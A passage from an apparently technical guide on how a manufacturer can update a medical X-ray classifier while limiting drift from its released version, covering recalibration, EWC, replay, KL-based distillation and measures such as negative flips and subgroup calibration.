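Under the invented statement, training can change any weight of the X-ray classifier by any amount. A manufacturer can limit these changes by holding most of the parameters fixed during training or by penalising movement away from v0. Tighter limits give more assurance about what the model will do after the next update, but leave it less room to adapt.

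### Moving one or two numbers

The tightest useful limit is to change only *a*, the constant in the calibration formula, and leave *b* at 1. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* describes this method for models that predict patients' outcomes after a stroke. Every patient's log-odds shift by the same amount, so the ranking of patients can't change, and capping *a* limits the change in every score. If *a* must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.90 can only move to between 0.85 and 0.94. At a threshold of 0.5, the program's answer can change only for patients whose scores were between 0.38 and 0.62.

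The cap also blocks some necessary corrections. When the disease became three times as common, raising the score of patients with the faint shadow from 31% to 63% required a = 1.35. With a capped at 0.5, their score would reach only 42%.

Changing b as well spreads the scores out or draws them closer together. *A multiple-model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* points out that this still does not change their ranking.

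Recalibrating a model can improve it almost as much as refitting it. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* compared several ways of updating a model for early pregnancies whose location doctors can't yet see. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. On later patients, the original model scored 0.172, compared with 0.165 after changing only the constants, 0.158 after full recalibration and 0.157 after refitting all the coefficients. On patients from other places, the scores were 0.286, 0.278, 0.267 and 0.266, in the same order. Recalibration achieved over 90% of the gain from refitting in both groups, although the study's statistical procedure for choosing between the methods still selected refitting.

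*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* applied the method repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. After every 500 new patients, the researchers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if its calibration error exceeded 0.03. All the updating methods they tried gave similar c-statistics, and changing the constant alone worked almost as well as changing both numbers.

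### Recalibration with a guarantee

If the correction updates itself after every patient, it could end up making the scores worse than v0's. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, designed a method that limits this risk. In its most flexible form, it combines the score from v0 with the score from a model that the manufacturer keeps retraining:

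new log-odds = a + b × (v0's score) + c × (retrained model's score)

The method starts with a bell-shaped probability distribution for a, b and c, centred on the values that reproduce v0. Each confirmed outcome then shifts this distribution according to Bayes' theorem. A narrower starting distribution makes the correction move more slowly. A second version allows for the right correction to change over time, which lets it adapt faster but weakens the guarantee.

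The guarantee concerns what Feng and colleagues call Type I regret, the average increase in loss compared with leaving v0 alone. For a correction with d adjustable numbers and T patients, they prove that the first version's regret is at most of the order of

(d / T) × ln(1 + T / d)

With 2 parameters and 2,400 patients, this is 0.006, ignoring constants. With the 513 parameters in a ResNet-18's last layer, it is 0.37, more than half the loss of 0.69 that comes from giving every patient a score of 0.5. The guarantee is therefore useful when there are only a few parameters, and Feng and colleagues say that it may mean little when there are many.

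The proof holds however the patients change, even if an adversary chooses the data. But it requires correct outcomes for an unbiased set of patients, which late labels and feedback loops prevent. It also covers only the average over the whole period. In one simulation, the retrained model suddenly deteriorated and the combined scores got worse before they recovered. Small groups of patients, such as those with pacemakers, have no protection unless the manufacturer runs a separate correction for each group. The formula must also include v0's score, or the correction can't return to v0.

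Feng and colleagues tested the method on 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco from 2012 to 2020, predicting which patients would be diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They chose settings that kept the regret bound within 5% of the original model's estimated loss. On a calibration index where 0 is perfect, the locked model scored 1.526 and the two versions of the recalibration scored 0.693 and 0.450. Combining the original with a continually retrained model raised the c-statistic from 0.904 to about 0.925. The retrained model alone reached 0.924, so the combination mainly added better calibration and the regret guarantee.

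*Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* describes how to update a and b continuously, with an extra step that guarantees calibrated scores whatever outcomes occur. But perfectly calibrated scores can still be useless. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the program gives everyone a score of 0.10, the scores are calibrated but don't distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

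### Changing part of the network

For the last layer, simple mathematics gives a limit that holds for every possible X-ray. The layer multiplies a list of features, z, by a list of weights, w, and adds a constant to get the log-odds. If training changes the weights by Δw and leaves everything else fixed, the log-odds change by at most

‖Δw‖ × ‖z‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the program caps the length of z at 10 and the manufacturer caps the length of Δw at 0.05. No patient's log-odds can then move by more than 0.5, the same limit as for the capped constant a. This protects patients with pacemakers even if none of them was in any test. It proves only that the new version stays close to v0, so v0's mistakes stay too.

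The same reasoning gives a much weaker guarantee for a whole network because later layers can amplify a change in an early one. If each of the 17 layers after the first could double a difference, the change could grow to 131,072 times its original size. A cap strict enough to prevent a large change in the output even then would allow almost no learning. Real amplification is usually far smaller, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

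Developers often train language models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to some of the layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. LoRA can represent the change to them as the product of a 1,000 × 8 table and an 8 × 1,000 table, which leaves 16,000 numbers to train. This restricts the directions in which the layer's weights can move, but not how far. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found that LoRA often reduced forgetting but that the models also learned less of the new material.

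A looser method lets the data choose which weights to change. Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Staying Alive*, updated networks that predict the behaviour of physical systems, such as a chemical reactor. Their method is a version of the Kalman filter, a standard tool for correcting an estimate as new measurements arrive. After each measurement, the program

1. compares the network's prediction with the measured value;
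2. works out how strongly each parameter affects the loss, and selects those with the largest slopes, for example the top 5%;
3. moves the selected parameters, using a table of how uncertain each one is and how their uncertainties are related.

In the simplest test, a network with 41 parameters had an average error of 0.122 without updates and 0.0028 with ordinary fine-tuning. The filter reduced it to 0.0009, whether it updated all the parameters or only the top 5%. For the reactor, the average squared error was 0.74 without updates, 0.029 with fine-tuning and 0.012 with the filter. The filter's error was identical to five digits whether it updated all 419 parameters, the top 5% or the top 1%, which suggests that the three runs did not really differ.

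The filter limits how many parameters move at each step, but it may select different ones at the next, so over a year all of them could move far. Hammond and colleagues wanted accuracy on current data and did not try to preserve performance on old data. Their largest network had 9,247 parameters, for which the table of uncertainties has about 86 million entries. The table for a ResNet-18 would have 121 trillion, so the manufacturer would have to restrict the filter to something like the last layer.

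### Why the anchor has to stay fixed

If training may change every weight, the manufacturer can discourage large changes by adding a penalty to the loss that grows with the model's distance from a reference point, called the anchor. The choice of anchor matters as much as the strength of the penalty.

Take a model with one parameter, w, which is 0 in v0. New data pull it towards 2, and the penalty pulls it back towards the anchor:

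L(w) = (w − 2)² + 3(w − anchor)²

The slope is zero at w = 0.5 + 0.75 × anchor. Every round of training ends at 0.5 if the anchor is always v0. If the anchor is instead the previous version, each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap to w = 2.

| Round | Anchored to v0 | Anchored to the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.64 |
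| 12 | 0.50 | 1.94 |

With the moving anchor, the penalty slows the model's drift but doesn't stop it. The monthly steps shrink from 0.5 in the first round to 0.02 in the twelfth, so a manufacturer that looks only at the latest step would think the model had settled near v0. Acceptance tests that compare each version only with the one before it have the same weakness.

A fixed anchor also has a drawback. If 2 is the right value, the model stays 1.5 away from it however much evidence arrives. The manufacturer can weaken the penalty. Replacing the 3 with 1, for example, lets w reach 1. It can also move the anchor to a later version, once it has validated that version as thoroughly as it validated v0.

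### Protecting the weights that matter most

A plain distance penalty treats all weights alike, although some can move a long way without affecting any answer. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own penalty:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_j (θ_j − θ_0,j)²

L_new is the loss on the new data, θ_0,j is the value of weight j in v0, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_j, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the loss on the old data rises when only weight j changes. The formula comes from approximating the old loss with a quadratic function centred on v0, so it assumes that v0 is at a minimum of that loss and that there were enough old cases to estimate the curvature.

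It also treats each weight separately, which can lead to a bad compromise. Consider again the two-weight classifier that forgot how to detect disease, where v0 has w₁ = 1 for a pale patch and w₂ = 0 for an irregular edge. On the old X-rays the two features always appeared together, so moving either weight alone does equal damage and both have the same F. The new X-rays show smooth implants, which should score 0, and they affect only w₁. If the penalty on each weight is its squared distance from v0, EWC minimises

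w₁² + (w₁ − 1)² + w₂²

and settles at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0. The old diseased X-rays and the implants now both score 0.5. A different λ moves both scores together, so no setting can separate the two groups. The right answer, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, requires the two weights to change in a coordinated way, and EWC's formula charges for each change as if the other had not happened.

Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Adaptation of DNN Classifiers using Elastic Weight Consolidation*, tested EWC on a network that reads handwritten digits and is then given blurred or noisy ones. At each of ten updates, they added an example the network had misread, along with slightly shifted and rotated copies. They always restarted from the original network and trained on all the new examples collected so far, so the starting point and the anchor stayed fixed. EWC kept accuracy on the original digits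 close to its starting level. Without it, accuracy varied widely and the network became much worse at reading some digits, even when the researchers tuned the learning rate to prevent this. The network trained without EWC did slightly better on the new examples.

Accuracy also fell on some kinds of noisy digit that were in neither the old training data nor the updates. Ghobrial and colleagues consider this acceptable because those digits lay outside the system's intended use. That reasoning may not apply in a hospital, where an untested kind of image could arrive the following week.

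A strong penalty can also make training unstable. In the one-parameter example anchored to v0, the slope is 8(w − 0.5), so each step multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1 − 8η. If the learning rate η is above 0.25, w overshoots 0.5 by more each time. Without the penalty, this happens only when η is above 1. Ghobrial and colleagues saw the same problem, so they tuned λ and η together.

### Replaying old cases

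Replay avoids the approximation by mixing stored old cases into the new training data. With both kinds of X-ray in training, the two-weight classifier gets both groups right, which EWC could not achieve. Replay keeps the loss low on the stored cases but doesn't limit how far the weights move. Its protection for other patients depends on how well the stored cases represent them.

Bilionis and colleagues tested logistic regression on diabetes data and found that training with a random sample of past data was as accurate as training with the full history, but the full history gave the most stable predictions. They measured stability by retraining on resampled data and counting how often the resulting models agreed about the same patient. Keeping the first model (v0) unchanged was not always the worst choice, so replay should have to beat both v0 and a model trained on only the latest batch.

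A random sample contains few rare cases, so the manufacturer may want to store every X-ray it gets of a diseased patient with a pacemaker. It also needs permission to keep patients' images for years and has to correct old labels when a diagnostic definition changes. The stored cases must not include any from the reference set.

### Keeping v0's outputs

The manufacturer can also penalise changes in the scores themselves. Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. In this case a frozen copy of v0 supplies the outputs, and the new version has to stay close to them while it learns from new cases:

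L(θ) = L_new(θ) + β × average KL(v0 ‖ new version)

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If v0 gives a patient a score of p and the new version gives q, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence is 0 when the two models' scores are equal. If v0's score is 0.90, the divergence is 0.04 for a new score of 0.80 and 0.37 for a new score of 0.50. These figures use what researchers call the forward KL divergence, which puts the original model first. With the new version first, the second figure would be 0.51.

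This penalty is unaffected by reordered units and other weight changes that leave the scores the same. It also needs no diagnoses, so the manufacturer can calculate it on last week's X-rays from every hospital without waiting three months for confirmation. But it preserves v0's errors along with its correct answers, and it applies only to the X-rays the manufacturer includes.

The average divergence can also stay small when a few patients' scores change a lot. Suppose v0 gives 1,000 patients a score of 0.90. If a new version lowers only ten of them to 0.10, the average divergence is about 0.018. If it lowers all 1,000 to about 0.835, the average is almost the same, but no patient's answer changes at a threshold of 0.5. A separate cap on the largest change for any patient would catch the first case.

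Padmanabhan and colleagues found that language models forgot roughly as much when a KL penalty was simply added to ordinary fine-tuning as when they were fine-tuned without one. They taught four models new facts from 5,000 invented news articles and 3,226 biomedical documents, then tested the abilities the models already had.

Making agreement with the model as it stood before the update the main goal of training gave better results. A frozen copy of that earlier model reads the beginning of a document and gives probabilities for the words of the next sentence. The model in training sees only that sentence and has to match those probabilities, which it can do only by learning what the beginning contained. In the model with 7 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score for following instructions by nearly 15 points and the score for mathematics by over 25. The new method lowered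 each by less than 5, and the model learned more of the new facts. If a manufacturer repeated this every month with the latest version as the frozen copy, the reference point would again move with each update.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model forgets. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning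 had reduced them substantially.

One proposed explanation for why reinforcement learning moves a model less than fine-tuning is that many tasks have several correct answers, and reinforcement learning favours those the model already tends to give. Suppose a model answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning can remove C and keep the ratio of A to B, giving 62.5% A and 37.5% B. Fine-tuning on examples that all say B moves the model to 100% B. Both models are always correct, but the KL divergence from the original, KL(new ‖ original), is 0.22 nats in the first case and 1.20 in the second.

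The researchers tested many predictors of forgetting on a small network trained on digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on forward KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for the distance that EWC penalises and 34% for the plain sum of the weight changes. They measured the divergence on the new task, so a manufacturer could calculate it without any old data. When they gave the network the correct labels closest to its existing answers, it forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning, which suggests that where the model ends up matters more than the training method.

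In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on one task harms performance on others, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models. They prove that reinforcement learning finds the successful model closest to the original. However, the proof assumes that any blend of two allowed models is also allowed, which is generally false for neural networks.

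*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and data sets. A linear fit would therefore explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The paper estimated divergence from only 100 examples, which may have weakened the measured correlation. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers more support for the link. It found that fine-tuned language models scored lower on safety and helpfulness as their divergence from the original grew.

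*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot models on one task after another. Reinforcement learning alone did not prevent forgetting. The models also needed extensive earlier training and LoRA. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), removing the KL penalty from two reinforcement learning methods made little difference. This fits the original finding by Shenfeld and colleagues, who also used no KL penalty.

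On this evidence, KL divergence is more reliable as a warning sign than as a penalty. The X-ray classifier would also benefit less from the effect described in *RL's Razor*, because each X-ray has one correct diagnosis, so training can't choose among equally good answers.

### Averaging old and new weights

A manufacturer can let training run freely and then go only part of the way from v0 to the result:

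θ = (1 − λ) θ_v0 + λ θ_new

In the one-parameter example, unrestricted training ends at 2, so averaging with v0 at λ = 0.25 gives 0.5, the same as the penalty. Averaging with the previous version instead gives the other column of the table, rising to 0.875, 1.16 and so on towards 2. The advantage of averaging over a penalty is that the manufacturer can try many values of λ after a single training run.

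Like other ways of merging models, this fails if a loss barrier separates the two versions. The manufacturer can then average the versions' scores instead of their weights, much as Feng and colleagues do when they combine v0 with a retrained model, but the product has to run both networks on every X-ray.

### Screening training data and gradients

The least restrictive methods don't limit how far the model can move, but try to remove the worst causes of drift. In the refinery simulation by Hammond and colleagues, a sensor developed a fault and the updated network learned to predict the sensor's false readings. The team recommends checking for faulty data alongside any automatic updating.

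When v0 was confident about an X-ray and the recorded diagnosis disagreed, it is safer to send the X-ray to a radiologist before training than to discard it. Discarding all such X-rays would remove many clerical errors, but it would also remove every implant case, since v0 gives these a score of 1 and their correct label is 0. The model most needs to learn from these implant cases. Bilionis and colleagues measure how far a new case is from its nearest neighbours in the training data, and withhold a prediction when the distance is too large. The manufacturer could use the same measurement to find unusual X-rays that need checking.

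Gradient clipping limits the damage from a bad case that passes the screen. If the gradient is longer than a chosen limit c, the program shortens it to c, so in plain gradient descent with learning rate η, no step can move the parameters further than ηc. With η = 0.001 and c = 1, one bad batch moves them by at most 0.001. But 10,000 steps in the same direction could still move them by 10, so clipping doesn't prevent gradual drift.

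A stricter screen compares each new gradient with the gradient on stored old cases. If following the new gradient would raise the loss on the old cases, the program removes the conflicting part. Suppose training on implants has moved the two-weight classifier to w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0. The loss on the implants is w₁², so its gradient is (1.8, 0). The loss on the old diseased X-rays is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so its gradient is (−0.2, −0.2). The gradients conflict because lowering w₁ alone would further reduce the scores of diseased patients. Removing the conflicting part leaves (0.9, −0.9), so the next step lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by the same amount. Repeated steps lead to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.9, where implants score 0 and diseased patients score 0.9.

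The screen did not prevent the first move from 1 to 0.9 because the old loss is at its minimum at v0, where its gradient is zero and the new gradient cannot conflict with it. Like replay, the method also needs stored cases, and its protection is only approximate when the steps are large.

### A training plan for the X-ray classifier

The manufacturer could first recalibrate v0 each month and check whether that corrects the problem. If the ranking of patients has got worse, it needs to retrain the weights. It would start from v0, train on all the confirmed cases collected since release and a stored sample of the original ones, and add a KL penalty towards v0 on recent X-rays from every hospital. Replay helps preserve accuracy on cases with known diagnoses, while the penalty limits changes in the model's predictions for patients whose diagnoses are not yet available. Training takes longer each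 month as the data accumulate.

To choose the penalty strength β, the manufacturer can train several versions with different values and compare them on a separate set of labelled X-rays. It shouldn't use the reference set for this, because picking the version that scores best on those cases makes that version look better than it is.

When each version is trained starting from v0 and stays within a distance r of it, two successive versions can still be as much as 2r apart, because they may move in opposite directions. Doctors would notice the change between versions more than the distance from v0, so the manufacturer has to measure both.

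## Measuring how far an updated model has moved

To compare a new version with v0, the manufacturer must be able to run v0 exactly as it ran on the day of its release. A copy of the weights is not enough, because an X-ray's score also depends on how the program resizes the image and adjusts its brightness, on the averages stored in the network's normalisation layers, and on the calibration formula.

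### What to save at release

For the X-ray classifier, the release baseline contains:

- the weights and the stored normalisation values
- the program code, with the exact version of every software library it uses
- the preprocessing steps that turn a hospital's file into the network's input
- the threshold and the calibration settings
- the reference set, with each patient's confirmed diagnosis, hospital, scanner model and any implants
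- v0's score and answer for every X-ray in the reference set

The saved scores let the manufacturer check its setup. Before each comparison, it runs v0 on the reference set again. If an X-ray that scored 0.74 at release now scores 0.71, something outside the network has changed, and the manufacturer has to correct it before comparing v0 with anything else. *Zap* (2018) describes a similar automated check in a system that predicts what people will do on a website or app. The system trains a new version every week and archives it with its statistics and examples. It also saves some examples with their predictions, and the software that serves the new version must reproduce those predictions exactly.

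Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*, say the baseline should include a test on at least one outside group of patients representative of the intended use. They add that repeated validation is practical only if the manufacturer can get confirmed diagnoses with reasonable effort, ideally automatically.

It also helps to know how much v0's scores vary when nothing about the patient has changed. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* reports an extreme example from cervical cancer screening, in which a model scored two photographs of the same precancerous cervix, taken during one visit, at 0.01 and 0.98. Locking a model doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees the same answer only for the same image. If the reference set includes some patients X-rayed twice on the same day, the manufacturer can compare the score changes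 caused by an update with the variation between same-day X-rays.

### Disagreement and negative flips

Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may give identical answers, or they may disagree on up to 20% of cases if their errors don't overlap. The share of cases on which two versions give different answers is their prediction disagreement, which Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) call "churn" in *Launch and Iterate*. In their example, a classifier with 91% accuracy replaces one with 90%, and the two can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases.

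A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. When there are only two possible answers, every disagreement is one or the other:

disagreement = positive flips + negative flips

change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips

The new version disagrees with the old one on 19% of cases and is 1 point more accurate, so it corrects 10% of cases and introduces errors in 9%. Accuracy would have risen by the same amount if it had corrected 1% and introduced no errors.

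Suppose the X-ray classifier's reference set includes 1,000 patients with the disease, and the first update, v1, gives these results:

| | v1 finds the disease | v1 misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 finds the disease | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| v0 misses it | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity falls only from 0.90 to 0.89, but 50 patients get a different answer, and 30 of those changes are negative flips. Published negative flip rates aren't always directly comparable because researchers divide by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all cases, which gives 3.0% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old version got right, which gives 3.3%. The two rates are close when the old version was accurate, but if it was right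 only a third of the time, the second rate is three times the first.

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) recommends also reporting what share of the new version's errors the old version made too. In the table, v0 missed 80 (73%) of the 110 patients whom v1 misses. This figure matters most when the new version is very accurate. If v1 missed only ten patients and v0 had found all ten, v1 would keep 98.9% of v0's correct answers, but all ten errors would be new to the doctors who use it.

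Doctors learn from experience where a program tends to fail, and new errors make that experience less useful. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (Suzuki, 2026) cites a user study in which updates that ignored the old model's behaviour made people less productive at making decisions with the model's help.

### How often answers flip

Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks trained on the same photographs and differing only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of test images, but their predictions differed on 10.4%. If half of these differences were negative flips, where a correct answer becomes wrong, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without improving accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced negative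 flips on about 3% of images.

In another test, Yan and colleagues trained a 12-million-parameter network twice. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, and 6.44% of images were negative flips. If the two networks had made their errors independently, 21% of images would have been negative flips (0.6976 × 0.3029). They then added a penalty for departing from the old network's outputs, with extra weight on images the old network had classified correctly. Negative flips fell to 2.35%, while the error rate hardly changed, at 30.47%. This partly addresses the objection that distillation preserves v0's mistakes along with its correct answers.

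*ELODI* (2022) reports that flips typically include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence, so a manufacturer that reviewed only X-rays with scores near the threshold would miss some flips.

The networks in these image experiments were trained separately, and an update that starts from v0 may well flip fewer answers. Releases of language models are closer to what happens in a product. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two pairs of releases on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question ten times because language models choose their words partly at random, and a question counted as changed only if the difference exceeded the estimated random variation.

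| Update | Accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

The new Llama did worse in physics and the new Qwen did worse in law, although both improved overall. The evidence for Qwen is weaker, because Cacioli found that randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many deteriorations as Qwen had shown. For the Llama pair, comparing one answer from each version missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. The X-ray classifier needs only one run per version, because each fixed version always gives the same X-ray the same score.

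### Finding flips without diagnoses

The manufacturer can count disagreements between v0 and the new version without knowing the right answers, which it would need to count negative flips. It can run both versions on last week's X-rays from all twenty hospitals and immediately see how many answers differ. If the two disagree on 100 of 20,000 X-rays, radiologists can read those 100 without knowing which version gave which answer.

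Cormier and colleagues calculated how many of the cases where the two versions disagree the new version must get right to show a statistically significant improvement at the 5% level. It needs 9 out of 10, 59 out of 100, or 527 out of 1,000. An update that changes many answers for a small gain therefore takes many labelled cases to check. In their example of a move from 90% to 91% accuracy, 10 labelled disagreements are enough if the versions disagree on 1% of cases, but almost 1,000 are needed if they disagree on 19%.

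For a medical product, the reviewers should also assess diseased and healthy patients separately. The 59 cases the new version gets right could all be false alarms it avoids, and the other 41 could be patients whose disease it now misses. Reviewers who read only the cases where the versions differ will also miss the patients whom both versions get wrong.

Predicting which answers have flipped is much harder without knowing the right answers. Sheng and Lu tried this on five updates of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ranking the questions on a multiple-choice test by how unsure the new model was. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, a flipped question ranked above an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time. Among all questions, the figure was 59% to 63%, where 50% is chance. The lower figure is more relevant in practice, since the operator of a deployed model doesn't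 know which of the old model's answers were right. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of requests with the highest predicted risk back to the old model. In the three examples they describe, this caught 29% to 40% of the flips with the better signal, but only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. In the other two, returning to the old model lost about as many correct answers as it recovered, or more.

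Retraining the model once on resampled data may identify unstable cases better than a single model's uncertainty does. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found on eight datasets that cases whose answers changed in one extra run were more likely to change in further retraining than cases where a single model was uncertain.

### Changes in calibration and in subgroups

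An update can change what a score means without changing any yes-or-no answers. Suppose v0 gives 200 patients scores of about 0.30, which matches the share who have the disease. If v1 gives the same patients scores of about 0.45, it overstates their risk by half. At a threshold of 0.5, both versions label all 200 negative, so disagreement is zero. However, a doctor who reads the score may order a scan at 0.45 but not at 0.30.

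To check whether an updated model's scores are still calibrated, the manufacturer sorts patients into groups by score and compares the average score in each group with the share who have the disease. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives a reason to expect scores to change after an update. In five separately trained ResNet-50 networks, each about 76% accurate, the probability assigned to the right answer could vary significantly even when all five chose it. Scores can vary in this way without the average calibration getting worse.

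The reference set needs a realistic proportion of diseased patients for this test. If half of its X-rays show the disease, as is common in test sets, a patient in the set with a given score is more likely to be ill than a hospital patient with the same score. The manufacturer then has to weight the cases to match the proportion in hospitals.

Calibration and accuracy also need checking within groups of patients. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) points out that an update designed to improve the average can make results worse for part of the population. The pacemaker patients described earlier are an example. If the reference set includes 20 of them with the disease, and v0 finds 18 but v1 misses all 18, they account for 18 of the 30 negative flips in the table.

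Small groups give imprecise estimates. If a model detects a condition in 18 of 20 patients who have it, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.99. To get a more precise estimate for patients with pacemakers, the manufacturer can include more of them than their share of the population, as long as it gives them less weight in the overall figures.

When a program scores a patient repeatedly, the timing of its alarms also matters. Hellmeier and colleagues discuss a commercial sepsis model that seems to have included doctors' orders for antimicrobial drugs in its score. An alarm that follows such an order is of little use, because the doctor already suspects an infection. An updated model could therefore detect as many cases as before but raise its alarms too late, so the manufacturer should compare when the two versions raise an alarm for the same patient.

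### Weights, features and explanations

The distance between the two versions' weights is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. Swapping the hidden units in the two-shadow network moves the weights by 4 without changing any score. Adding 0.2 to the constant in the X-ray classifier's last layer moves the parameters by only 0.2, but flips the answer for every patient whose score was between 0.45 and 0.50.

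Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, propose measuring the distance between the outputs instead. For N X-rays, this is

distance = √[ (1/N) Σ (v1's score − v0's score)² ]

It has the same strengths and weaknesses as the average KL divergence, so the manufacturer should also list the largest changes for single patients. A weight distance of zero still confirms that the network itself is unchanged, and a monthly step much larger than usual is a reason to look for a fault in the training. The loss barrier between two versions can give similar false alarms.

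Researchers also compare the networks' internal features. For a ResNet-18, the angle between v0's list of 512 features for an X-ray and v1's list shows how far those features have moved. But if v1 has the same features in a different order, the angle changes even though its answers don't. SVCCA reduces this problem by looking for combinations of features that rise and fall together in the two networks. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) used it on networks of identical design and found very little similarity in two convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small areas of an image.

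Changes in the features also do not reliably predict errors. In Sheng and Lu's experiments on school mathematics problems, they ranked negative flips above other cases at most 59% of the time. On harder problems, however, they were the most useful signal for two of the updates.

Many imaging products show doctors a heat map of the areas that most influenced the score. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared such maps for glaucoma models of the same design, trained on different portions of the data. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the typical correlation between the maps was between 0 and 0.25 for two of the four designs and higher for the other two. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) explains how maps can disagree like this. It proves that two models can give every case the same label and still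 have completely different gradients, which are used to calculate many of these maps.

A changed heat map may mean that the model now relies on something else, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of the image, or only that heat maps are unstable. The manufacturer can measure this instability by running the same update twice, with the training data in different random orders, and comparing the maps.

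Explanations are easier to compare for a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer by following yes-or-no rules. One of Suzuki's measures counts the inputs that appear in one version's explanation but not the other's, and divides by the total number of inputs. If a tree with ten inputs used to flag a patient because of age and blood pressure, and now does so because of age and heart rate, two inputs differ and the measure is 0.2. Suzuki also tested trees that learn continuously from a stream of data, and found that their small, frequent updates did not necessarily keep explanations stable over longer periods.

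| Comparison | Needs diagnoses | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction disagreement | No | Any change in the answers | Whether the change is an improvement |
| Negative flips | Yes | New errors | Changes in scores that don't cross the threshold |
| Calibration | Yes | Scores that over- or understate the risk | Opposite errors that cancel out |
| Subgroup performance | Yes | Harm to a particular group | Groups that nobody has defined or that are too small |
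| Output distance | No | Changes in the scores | Large changes for a few patients |
| Internal features | No | Changes in how the network represents an image | Whether patients are affected |
| Explanations | No | A possible change in what the model relies on | Changes that the explanation method doesn't capture |
| Weight distance | No | Any change to the stored parameters | Changes in preprocessing or the threshold |

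### Learning, potential and retention

All these comparisons use the same patients for both versions. When the patients change too, the earlier comparison of v12 with v0 separates the two effects over a whole year. Burgon and colleagues propose three measures that do this one update at a time, using any score S that suits the product. Write v for the new version, u for the version before it, and D(v) and D(u) for the test data collected at each step:

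learning = S(v | D(v)) − S(u | D(v))

potential = S(u | D(u)) − S(u | D(v))

retention = weighted average of S(v | D) over all earlier test data D

Learning measures how much better the new version performs than the old one on current patients. Potential measures how much worse the old version performs on current patients than on earlier ones, and so how much there is to gain by updating. The change in the headline score is learning minus potential. Retention measures how well the new version performs on earlier patients.

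Suppose v0 has a sensitivity of 0.90 on the original patients and 0.84 on new ones, while v1 has a sensitivity of 0.82 on the original patients and 0.89 on the new ones.

| | Original patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| v1 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Learning is 0.89 − 0.84 = 0.05, potential is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, and retention is 0.82. V1's latest result is only 0.01 below v0's validation result, but v1's sensitivity on the original patients is 0.08 lower than v0's.

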